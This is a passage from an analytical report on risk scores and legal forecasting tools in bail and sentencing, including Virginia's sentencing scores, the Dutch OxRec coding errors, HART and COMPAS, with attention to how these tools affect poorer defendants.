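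*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), in which the trial's researchers use the same data to design better recommendations, mentions the link between socio-economic status and the ability to post bail but sets it aside to concentrate on the algorithm. That is reasonable for a paper about statistical methods, but a poor defendant would still want to know what happened to people who received the same decision and could not pay.

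### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. If a score fell below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended diversion, an alternative to incarceration, but the judge made the final decision.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below and just above the risk score cutoff that a tool used to recommend diversion from jail or prison. The two groups had almost the same risk, but the tool recommended diversion only for people below the cutoff. Those people were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice therefore affected judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

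Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing changes in sentences for offenders it covered with changes for other offenders. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same because judges became more lenient to people with low scores and harsher to people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The scores may not have been informative enough, since even under ideal conditions the available facts explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

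Some groups did worse, though, including young defendants, who generally have higher risk scores. Their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative increase would have been about 15 points. Judges continued their traditional practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency, which protected young defendants from most of the tool's effect.

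Judges' discretion did not protect every defendant. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but they did find one in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Skeem and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the labourer and the technician, but Stevenson and Doleac's finding concerns race and comes from real sentences.

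### Small averages and poor defendants

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all. In one laboratory study they describe, participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. Some of the other evidence looks less modest. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which the review calls a small reduction. But if half of all defendants would otherwise go to jail, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers the share to

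0.63 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 39%.

That would be a large change if it were real, but more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, which is the better reason to discount it.

A small average effect can hide a large effect on poor defendants. In Skeem and colleagues' experiment, the risk information raised the average chance of incarceration for the labourer and the technician from 52.7% to 52.8%, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the judges had ignored the information.

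The effects cancel like this only if there are similar numbers of poor and affluent defendants. In a court where 80% of defendants are poor, the same effects would raise incarceration by

0.8 × 15.4 − 0.2 × 15.1 ≈ 9 percentage points.

A trial the size of Wisconsin's should be able to detect a change that big. If half the cases were in each arm and about 30% had the outcome, its margin of error would be roughly 4 points. The field evidence therefore counts against the idea that risk scores shift every decision as much as they did in the experiment.

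The trial is much weaker evidence against an effect on borderline cases. If only one case in five could reasonably go either way, and the scores affect only those, the 9 points shrink to less than 2 across all cases, which the trial could easily miss. It could also miss an effect on a minority group. For a group that makes up a fifth of the defendants, the margin of error would be about 9 points, even if the court had recorded who belonged to it.

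A tool can also hurt poor people more even when judges treat them the same as everyone else. Suppose a tool leads judges to require cash bail from 2 more defendants in every 100, among both poorer and better-off defendants. If 60% of the poorer defendants and 10% of the better-off ones cannot pay, the change jails an extra 1.2 of every 100 poorer defendants and 0.2 of every 100 better-off ones. A study of the judges' decisions would correctly find that they treated both groups equally, because the difference comes from who can pay.

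Most field studies cannot show whether predictions affect poorer defendants differently, because they examine race, gender and age. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity but also reported a shortage of good studies. Researchers would need to compare defendants with different incomes, and courts often do not record income.

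### When judges depart from the advice

A judge who rejects a tool's advice may well rely on the defendant's circumstances instead. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the 2024 version of the Virginia study found that employment helped predict when judges would depart from the tool's recommendation and was associated with more lenient sentences. The graduate would benefit from this discretion, but the labourer works just as hard and may have no way to prove it.

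The review also describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which compared judges who outperformed an algorithm with those who did worse. The worse group was significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some judges treat living far away as a sign of risk even when a tool's prediction doesn't support this.

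Adler, Picard and Flood explain that pretrial tools are meant to get judges to consult statistics as well as their own judgment. Under money bail, though, a judge can accept a low risk score and still set bail that the defendant cannot afford, in which case the score does very little for the defendant.

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing somewho reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low risk score can take some of the responsibility off the judge. Virginia also introduced a tool for sex offenders that could only lengthen the sentences the guidelines recommended, yet sentences for that group became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges a political defense for leniency, but they do not claim to have proved it.

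Judges can also use risk scores to justify harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who did this by invoking scores selectively in pretrial hearings. They were under pressure to get through too many cases with too few resources, and to look responsible to the public. A judge who cites high scores and doesn't mention low ones may release the same share of defendants as before, but defendants will find the harsh decisions harder to challenge.

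Interviews with 23 judges and other officials in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) indicate that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool. Skeem and colleagues warn that seeing a score could affect how a judge views a defendant even if the judge rejects the score.

It may also matter whether the tool gives the judge a prediction or a recommendation. The economist Albright distinguishes the two in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. A prediction gives information about the defendant, while a recommendation could also change the consequences of a mistake for the judge. A judge can better defend a release by citing guidelines that recommended it than by citing a 12% chance that the defendant would miss court. A developer who wants judges to release more people who cannot afford bail might therefore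 achieve more by changing the recommendation than by improving the prediction.

### Defence lawyers who did not use the forecast

Defence lawyers may make little use of forecasts, though they might seem better recipients than judges. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave sentence-prediction software to public defenders, the state-funded lawyers who represent poor defendants in the United States. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing.

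Accuracy was not the problem, because the software predicted sentences better than the defenders did. Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to other reasons:

- The lawyers had settled ways of working and doubted that the software would be worth the trouble of changing them.
- Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked facts they knew about the client, even when its predictions were still better than their own.
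- Designing the algorithm raised difficult ethical questions, which also reduced trust.

The distrust is understandable. A lawyer may have information that the software lacks, such as that the client has just found a job or that a brother will stand surety. But this information may not improve the forecast if the lawyer gives it too much weight. Lawyers might have been less resistant to a tool that showed its usual prediction and let them record what was missing, though Abrams and colleagues' first reason suggests that many would not have opened it.

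The failure is frustrating because the project may have been designed to answer one of the most important questions about such tools. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal law blog Simple Justice, includes a recruiting message that seems to describe an early version of it. The software would help defenders decide when to accept a plea deal and when to push for a better one. It could also "demonstrate to a skeptical client that they are getting a good deal". The plan was to choose at random which lawyers received the tool and which of them showed its forecasts to clients.

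That use is a little worrying. A client may have good reasons to be sceptical, and a percentage is hard to dispute. A defender with hundreds of other cases also has a reason to end this one quickly. But a lawyer could equally use the same forecast to recognise that a prosecutor's offer is unusually harsh, so it could help or harm clients.

Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one public defence investigator. Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI to sort through evidence, such as hours of police video. The interviewees considered defence strategy and courtroom work the least suitable tasks for AI. Strategy depends on what the client wants and on knowing the local judges and prosecutors, and some defenders work it out by walking from office to office to talk to colleagues.

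One participant warned that judges and prosecutors may not behave as court opinions suggest. This is a serious objection to bail predictors that learn from published judgments, because a predictor can match the written record and still be wrong about how a particular judge will respond at a hearing. A lawyer who appears before that judge every week may predict the response more accurately.

About 59% of the 17 participants had not used AI for their professional work. They cited its cost, office rules, unsatisfactory output and, above all, confidentiality. The interviews began in March 2025, and models have improved much since then, so the complaints about quality may be out of date. But sending a client's secrets to an outside company is still a risk, even with better models. The sample is also small and unusual. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers and got few replies, and six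 of the participants were law professors.

A few participants asked AI to rewrite letters in plainer language, which would help the labourer more than a forecast. One suggested asking for a sixth-grade reading level because many clients had not gone far in school. Someone who cannot read at all would still need to hear the letter from a person or a recording.

### People who ask a chatbot themselves

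Clients also bring AI advice to their lawyers. One of Cheong and colleagues' participants said that clients arrive with things they got from ChatGPT, and "we have to try to talk them out of that". The lawyer then has a chance to correct mistakes that a person without a lawyer would have to find alone.

Very little research follows such people to the end of their cases. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed the evidence on civil, family and administrative justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust. The review mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development in the United Kingdom, but found no UK study of how an AI-assisted process affected the individuals whose matters it sorted, advised on or decided. Evaluations usually asked staff whether a tool saved time. Criminal cases were outside the review's main scope, but Sargeant thinks the same problems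 probably exist there.

Kuk and Harašta, whose work Sargeant summarises, examined 3,847 questions that 1,252 people asked a chatbot for Czech law. About 70% of the questions contained no facts about the person's situation. Only 3.4% combined facts, a specific question and clear instructions about the answer.

If the labourer types "will I get bail", any legal assistant that makes forecasts can only give him an average for everyone, or guess. It should ask about the charge, the time he has spent in custody and whether anyone can stand surety. The graduate is more likely to supply these facts without prompting, so he may get a better forecast from the same software even if it isn't biased against either man.

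People also find it hard to notice a bad answer. In a study by Hagan, 15 American adults used Google's Bard chatbot to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose with use from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although some answers contained invented cases or referred them to organisations that could not help. They did not recognise these errors and mostly ignored the warnings about relying on it. Still, seven of the 15 planned to use the answer as a starting point and check it elsewhere. The participants tended to be better off and comfortable with technology, so they probably had more ways to check than the labourer would.

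Schneiders and colleagues ran experiments with 288 people and found that participants who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When participants knew the source, the difference disappeared. The researchers note that the model's advice was more complex and often sounded more confident. Telling users that a forecast comes from software may therefore make them somewhat more careful, but it will not help them judge whether the forecast is right.

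Sargeant also points to a gap in quality between free and paid chatbots. In a 2024 study, Ryan and Hardie tested four chatbots on questions about English law and found that only 13% of the first answers were correct. The paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools. All four are now obsolete, so the 13% figure isn't evidence of how accurate current models are, but poorer people will still get worse advice if the best models cost money.

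### Checking legal advice on Reddit

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit posts by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. They collected 153 first-hand accounts, posted from January 2023 to January 2026 in three legal forums and three AI forums. In 77% of these, the AI had drafted a letter or document. About a third involved strategy or negotiation, which is closer to what a forecasting tool would do.

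Only 17.3% of the accounts mention an independent check, such as consulting a second model, a professional or an official source. Separately, people in 19.6% of the discussions asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice before acting on it. The true rate of checking is probably higher, because some people will have checked without saying so.

People who want their legal advice checked on Reddit are likely to get more responses in AI forums than in legal forums, but a smaller share of those responses will discuss the substance of their problem. Posts received an average of 38.4 responses in the AI forums and 2.5 in the legal forums. About 11% of responses in the AI forums discussed the substance, compared with about 66% in the legal forums.

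Among the accounts with a clear result, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. This is poor evidence that the advice works, since people who win have more reason to post and nobody verified the results. Some of the successes seem to come from sending letters that look as if a lawyer wrote them. One landlord reportedly dropped a fee within minutes of receiving such a letter. A bail court is unlikely to be persuaded so easily, and people reported good outcomes less often against stronger opponents. Half of those facing someone without a lawyer reported a good outcome, compared with 26% of those whose opponent had a lawyer.

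Only 20 of the 153 accounts concern criminal or traffic matters, and 16 describe a dispute with the state. Five of those 16 report a good outcome and one reports a bad one. The study shows that people act on AI advice without mentioning that they checked it, but it provides almost no evidence about defendants in custody, who usually cannot post on Reddit.

### What a discouraging forecast might do

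None of these studies measures whether a pessimistic forecast changes a defendant's plea, a bail application or the search for a lawyer. There are reasons to expect some effect. Bushway, Redlich and Norris, in *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The "Shadow Of The Trial"*, examined the theory that plea deals depend on what people expect to happen at trial. They gave a hypothetical case to 1,585 prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges, and asked about the chance of conviction, the likely sentence and the best acceptable plea. These were people's own estimates, with no software involved. In its simplest form, the theory is

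longest sentence worth accepting = chance of conviction at trial × sentence after conviction.

A defendant could easily put the wrong forecast into this formula. Suppose 100 earlier defendants faced a similar charge. Sixty pleaded guilty, and 15 of the other 40 lost at trial. A tool that learns from all 100 will count the guilty pleas as convictions and forecast a 75% chance of conviction. If the sentence after a trial would be 12 months, a defendant who uses that figure should accept a deal of up to 9 months. But only 15 of the 40 who went to trial lost, or 37.5%, so he should accept no more than 4.5 months.

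The right answer for him may lie somewhere between the two, because people with stronger defences are probably more willing to go to trial. But 75% is clearly wrong, because it includes guilty pleas as if they were defeats at trial. Some of the 60 may have pleaded guilty only to get out of jail, as research on American pretrial detention suggests. If so, their pleas would push the next defendant towards pleading guilty too.

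Giving up on finding a lawyer could also harm a defendant. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty policies, reports on a 2020 study of 600 cases in Santa Clara County, California. Early access to a public defender made release before trial quicker and more likely, reduced convictions and led to more dismissals. The Indian prison clinics had no detectable effect on bail, so going without a lawyer might matter less for the labourer at that stage, but he could still miss the chance of an early dismissal.

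How people respond to a prediction may depend largely on what the assistant displays next to it. "You have a 40% chance of bail" could sound hopeless to one person and encouraging to another. A legal aid authority could test this by randomly assigning users to see either the percentage alone or the percentage with a next step, such as how to contact a lawyer or ask for a lower surety. It could then count how many people in each group applied for bail.

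## Justice tools that have used income and address

From 2018 until February 2026, Dutch probation officers had to use a tool called OxRec to calculate a risk score for everyone they wrote advice about. The score depended partly on the person's income, neighbourhood, employment status and years of schooling. OxRec is therefore the closest real-world equivalent to an assistant that uses all four socio-economic inputs, although it predicts risk rather than decisions. Its faults are unusually well documented because government inspectors read the source code.

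### From thirteen answers to the judge

OxRec, short for Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that someone will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one year and within two. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), which the Dutch justice inspectorate published on 12 February 2026, lists the 13 inputs in the Dutch version:

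- sex, age and marital status,
- length of detention, and present and past convictions for violence,
- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems,
- years of schooling, employment, income level and a neighbourhood score.

Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The developers used Cox regression, which predicts how soon an event will happen. Adding *b* to the total multiplies the person's rate of reoffending by e^*b*, so drug misuse multiplies the rate by about 1.5 and being a woman multiplies it by about 0.26. A formula converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending, which determines the person's label. For general reoffending within two years, under 30% is "low", 30% to 49% is "medium" and anything higher is "high". For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

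A probation officer interviews the person, contacts people around them and collects court records. The officer then answers the OxRec questions, sees the result and is immediately asked for a final judgement of the risk. The software copies the percentages and labels into the report. The report goes to the prosecutor, the judge and the person it describes, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

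The advice in these probation reports influences decisions such as pretrial detention and the choice of sentence, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's internal memo *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). The inspectors found OxRec mentioned in 97 published court rulings. The real number is probably higher, since Dutch courts publish only some rulings. Officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

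### Three coding errors

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found three errors in the probation service's software, all present since 2018:

1. The programmers had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it. The software overestimated the risk of people who were not detained and underestimated the risk of prisoners.
2. The software treated prisoners who had been inside for less than six months as if they were not detained.
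3. In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so drug users got scores that were too low.

The first two errors cancelled out for short-term prisoners. The software wrongly sent them to the formula for people outside detention, but the two formulas had been swapped, so they got the correct one for prisoners. Correcting only the swap would therefore give them the wrong formula.

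The third error was small. It lowered a drug user's rate of reoffending by a factor of e^(0.512 − 0.571) ≈ 0.94. For someone whose correct two-year risk was 40%,

risk with the wrong weight = 1 − 0.6^0.94 ≈ 38%.

The swap mattered much more. It probably helped some prisoners and hurt some suspects who were at home awaiting trial, because the software applied the formula that gives higher risk ratings to those suspects. None of the three errors involved income or address, and correcting them would not change the role of either input.

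### Was the risk wrong in a quarter of cases?

*Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), an English repost of a press release from the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, reports that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. The full report gives a lower figure, 21%, which does not come from real recommendations.

The inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million of them. For each one they calculated the risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did it, and compared the labels.

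| Label from the Dutch software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

This is a good way to find out whether the errors were serious, but a poor way to estimate how many people they affected, because it counts every combination once, however rare. A highly educated married woman with a high income and two years in prison counts as much as a young unemployed man with a short record, although probation officers meet far more people like him. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 21% by 43,500 and conclude that there were about 9,000 wrong labels a year.

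Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. Suppose that three-quarters of the combinations describe prisoners, and that the software gives 19% of them too low a label. Suppose that the other quarter describe people outside detention, and that it gives 27% of them too high a label. These invented figures roughly reproduce the inspectors' results for general reoffending. But if 80% of the people whom officers actually assess are outside detention, then

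too low = 0.20 × 19% ≈ 4%,
too high = 0.80 × 27% ≈ 22%.

Most of the wrong labels would then be too high. The inspectors were right that a correct tool would have given a higher risk for most combinations, but it may not have done so for most people.

Besides the coding errors, the 21% also includes the effect of leaving out two of the original tool's inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version leaves out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would be direct discrimination. Instead, it gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for having such a background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. The simulation counts the difference between this and the original tool as an error, so some of the "wrong" labels result from the decision not to score people by ethnicity.

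The government has repeated the 21% figure as if the software errors alone explained it. In the parliamentary exchange *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), member of parliament Struijs asked about errors in "a quarter" of cases, and State Secretary Van Bruggen answered with 21% for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. Van Bruggen added that nobody can now establish whether officers would have given different advice, because human judgement was always involved.

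That is true of the advice but not of the scores. If the probation service kept the officers' answers, it could run them through the correct formula and count how many real people got a label that was too high and how many got one that was too low. It could also check whether people on low incomes got more than their share of the labels that were too high. These counts would be much more useful than the 21%.

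### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

OxRec would have had problems even without errors in its code. Researchers at Oxford University developed it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch used it on prisoners, convicted people outside prison, and suspects who had not been convicted.

The probation service asked the developers to test the tool on Dutch data first. The developers used records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending. They then lowered everyone's predictions by the same factor so that the average matched the Dutch rate. This didn't change the weight given to each characteristic, so if having no job matters less for reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden, unemployed people will still score too high relative to everyone else.

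The tool also ranked Dutch people less accurately. Its AUC, or area under the curve, fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing at random would give 0.50. At 0.68, the tool puts such a pair in the wrong order about one time in three.

Part of the decline may come from changes to the questions. The Dutch definitions differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 inputs. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and looking after children also counted. A Dutch parent at home with children therefore got the same credit as a Swedish person with a paid job. Nobody checked whether the weight based on Swedish data suited the broader definition.

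Leaving out severe mental illness caused another error. The Dutch test data did not include it, so the software scored everyone as if they had no severe condition such as psychosis, and officers had no way to enter one. People with these conditions got lower scores than the developers intended. Removing an input properly means refitting all the weights without it, because each weight depends on the others. The probation service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018, but it never retrained the model.

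### "Flipping a coin"

Official policy was that OxRec supported the officer's judgement and did not replace it. Officers could depart from the result if they gave reasons. In a training podcast, however, they heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply push OxRec aside. A speaker also suggested that, if the tool gives a low risk and the officer thinks it is medium, the officer should check whether the percentage is only a point or two short of medium and adjust the professional judgement accordingly.

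The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thinks officers could come to rely too heavily on the tool because of this training, together with being asked for a final judgement right after seeing the score. The inspectors interviewed five officers, who partly confirmed this. Officers said that the score counted as much as their own assessment, that it saved them thinking and explaining, and that they sometimes used it to decide doubtful cases. Some also said they could certainly depart from it. Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits were.

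Officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78% of cases, but as in the Wisconsin bail trial, agreement alone does not show that the score influenced the decision. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the strongest links with officers' final judgement of general risk, and that OxRec had the strongest link with their judgement of violence risk. This is better evidence that the score mattered, but an officer's judgement and a model's score will also tend to agree when they are based on the same facts.

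The officers could not see the weights either. If a man scored 52%, the screen did not show whether this was mainly because of an earlier assault or because he was unemployed, poor and living in a deprived area. Without that information, neither an officer nor a defence lawyer who has only the percentage from the report can correct for it, although anyone with enough time could look up the published formula.

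The privacy failures were more basic. European data protection law requires an organisation to assess the privacy risks before it profiles people in this way. The probation service had assessed its advice process as a whole, but the assessment did not mention the algorithms. Two of the three organisations that make up the service also left risk assessment out of their public privacy statements.

### Income and neighbourhood

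In 2020, before the inspection, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to indirect ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in some neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister at the time replied that the score measured socio-economic status. Neither reply answers his objection, because a score can measure poverty accurately and still be a proxy for ethnicity.

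The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats income and neighbourhood as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an organisation may use them only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the predictions, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had shown none of this and concluded that the service's use of the two inputs was prohibited.

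That finding is about missing justification. The coding errors are certain, but the discrimination is possible and unproven, because nobody has measured whether OxRec made more mistakes about poor people or people with a migration background.

The probation service had argued in its defence that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered, changing the predicted risk by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. But that is also a reason to drop the score, since the tool would lose little accuracy without it, and it is hard to see how including it could be a substantial improvement.

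A difference of two percentage points can still matter to someone near a cutoff. Suppose two men give the same answers except for their address, and one scores 29% and the other 31%. The first man's report will read "low" and the second man's "medium". An officer who followed the podcast's advice about results just short of a cutoff would be paying attention to the range in which the address could decide the rating.

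The effect of income in OxRec is unknown. Removing it might make little difference, because the tool would still use whether the person had a job and how long they had gone to school. Retraining OxRec without income could increase the weights on those two factors, much as address and type of lawyer made up for deleted income in the earlier example of a divided city.

The government's position is that distinguishing people by neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the member of parliament Coenradie suggested that ignoring neighbourhood, income and education could make risk estimates less realistic, and State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that this was a risk. According to his reply, the service will remove an input only if it leads to an unjustified distinction.

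Coenradie and the inspectors both accept that the inputs need a justification, but they differ over what should happen until there is one. The inspectors' approach seems better, because a person whose liberty is at stake should not have to wait for the study. Coenradie's concern is also reasonable, but the probation service could test it by retraining the model with and without each input and comparing the results on later cases, both overall and among people on low incomes. The test would have to allow for heavier policing in poor neighbourhoods, which can make an address seem more useful than it is.

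Van Bruggen said that nobody was known to have been punished too heavily because of the tool. This is weak reassurance, because the government also says that nobody can reconstruct what the advice would have been. Westerik, an official, gave a more careful answer to the television programme Nieuwsuur. Westerik could not rule out that the system had caused some people to be released too early or given longer sentences, but thought the likelihood "very low" (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

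### The pause

The inspectors warned the heads of the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report came out. The government says it took this long to prepare new working methods for so many officers. That may be true, but in the meantime officers, who had been taught to trust the tool's scores, kept putting them in their reports even though their managers knew the scores were faulty.

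The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) describes the suspension of OxRec as a pause. Probation officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may check the result. The probation service has ordered the missing privacy assessment and will verify all the software before it uses OxRec again. It is also investigating whether using income and neighbourhood leads to discrimination. Three other risk tools, for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, remain in use. None of them uses income or address, and the inspectors found no coding errors in them.

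The ministry expected to report to parliament in the autumn of 2026. OxRec's status at the end of the year is unconfirmed. The Algorithm Register lists it as "In development", but that entry dates from 16 February, so it doesn't show whether officers have since resumed using OxRec. According to the entry, a new validation on Dutch data is under way.

The probation service should use the pause to test whether officers' judgements are really no more accurate than a coin toss. Officers are now making thousands of judgements without the score. If they record them in the same way as before, the service can check them in two years against who reoffended.

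### Three earlier tools

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), used by police in Durham, England, is the model discussed earlier with 34 inputs, two of them based on postcodes. From 2017 it helped custody officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed a rehabilitation contract. The tool sorted people into high, moderate and low risk, and Checkpoint was meant for the moderate group, so a person's address could affect whether they ended up in court.

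HART's two postcode inputs were the first part of the person's postcode and Mosaic, a marketing product from the credit company Experian that sorts households and postcodes into types. The privacy group Big Brother Watch drew public attention to Mosaic in 2018, pointing to labels such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Oswald and colleagues, some of whom had helped build HART, had already raised the problem of postcodes and discussed removing one of the two inputs. Most of the other inputs concerned past offending, so the postcodes were probably not the main influence on most results. Durham stopped using HART in 2020, citing the resources needed to keep the model up to date.

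In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using software that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. A state-owned company, Sarawak Information Systems, built it from cases decided between 2014 and 2019. Judges could depart from the recommendation. The company removed race from the inputs, but other inputs could still act as proxies for it, as they could for migration background after its removal from OxRec.

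This case shows less about income and address than the others, because the tool's weights are not public and it is unclear how far a defendant's job or means affected the result. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, objected when a court used the tool on a client, arguing that software cannot exercise a judge's discretion over mitigating facts. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, questioned whether five years of cases were enough. Despite these objections, Malaysia later tried the software in courts outside Borneo.

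**COMPAS** is a commercial risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, saw when deciding on release before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the American news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score.

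The developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This comparison tests for equal predictive value, which is closely related to full calibration but not the same. Both sides had calculated correctly. Overall, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, and with those rates, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants.

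In 2019 the economist Barenstein showed that ProPublica had wrongly included some people who were arrested again but whose two-year follow-up had not yet ended. This error raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the share of high-scoring people who were arrested again, which is the figure Northpointe relied on.

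The argument was about race, but the COMPAS questionnaire also covered poverty in some detail. ProPublica published a version with 137 questions. It asked:

- how often the person had barely enough money to get by, and how often they worried about financial survival,
- whether they had a job, and how hard it would be to find one above the minimum wage,
- how often they had moved in the past year, and whether they had a regular address,
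- whether there was much crime in their neighbourhood.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes many separate scales. Answers about money or housing can go into a scale of the person's needs, which might lead to help, so these answers did not all necessarily raise the risk score. The violent reoffending score does include a scale for work and education, and the separate score for pretrial risk includes employment and how settled the person's housing is. The graduate would do better than the labourer on all of these. ProPublica did not compare error rates by income, so the most famous dispute about a justice algorithm barely dealt with poverty.

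COMPAS stayed in use. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, in which a man objected to its role in his sentence. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to base the decision to imprison someone on it, and required a written warning about its limitations. As with OxRec, the safeguards depend on the reader of the report giving the score less weight than a precise percentage or ranking seems to justify.

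The four tools differ most in what happened after someone found a fault. Only the Dutch inspectors had the power to demand the source code, and they found errors that seven years of routine use had not revealed.

| Tool | Socio-economic inputs | Decision affected | Who found the fault | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, Netherlands | Income, job, schooling, neighbourhood score | Advice on pretrial detention, sentence and early release | Van Dijck (neighbourhood, 2020); government inspectors (code, data, privacy, both proxies) | Swapped formulas corrected in 2025; paused in February 2026; review of income and neighbourhood |
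| HART, England | Part of the postcode; Mosaic neighbourhood type | Access to a programme that avoids prosecution | Its own researchers and Big Brother Watch | Police stopped using it in 2020 |
| Sentencing tool, Sabah and Sarawak | Weight of job and income unclear; race removed | Recommended sentence for drug possession and rape | A defence lawyer and a think tank | Trials continued and spread to other courts |
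| COMPAS, United States | Work and education in the violence score; employment and housing in the pretrial score | Release before trial; sentence in some states | ProPublica (error rates by race) | Wisconsin required warnings; the tool stayed in use |

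## Whether poverty may count in a legal forecast

The Dutch inspectors objected to OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood because nobody had justified it, which leaves open whether any justification would be good enough. There are roughly four views: that forecasts should leave poverty out, that they may include it under strict conditions, that they should use it only to help people, and that forecasts should not be used to decide anyone's liberty.

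The views are easier to compare when applied to the same forecast. Suppose an assistant uses the labourer's income, occupation, literacy and distance from court to estimate a 60% chance that he will still be in jail in 30 days. The labourer himself, someone at a legal aid office, or the judge at his bail hearing could see this number.

### Leaving poverty out

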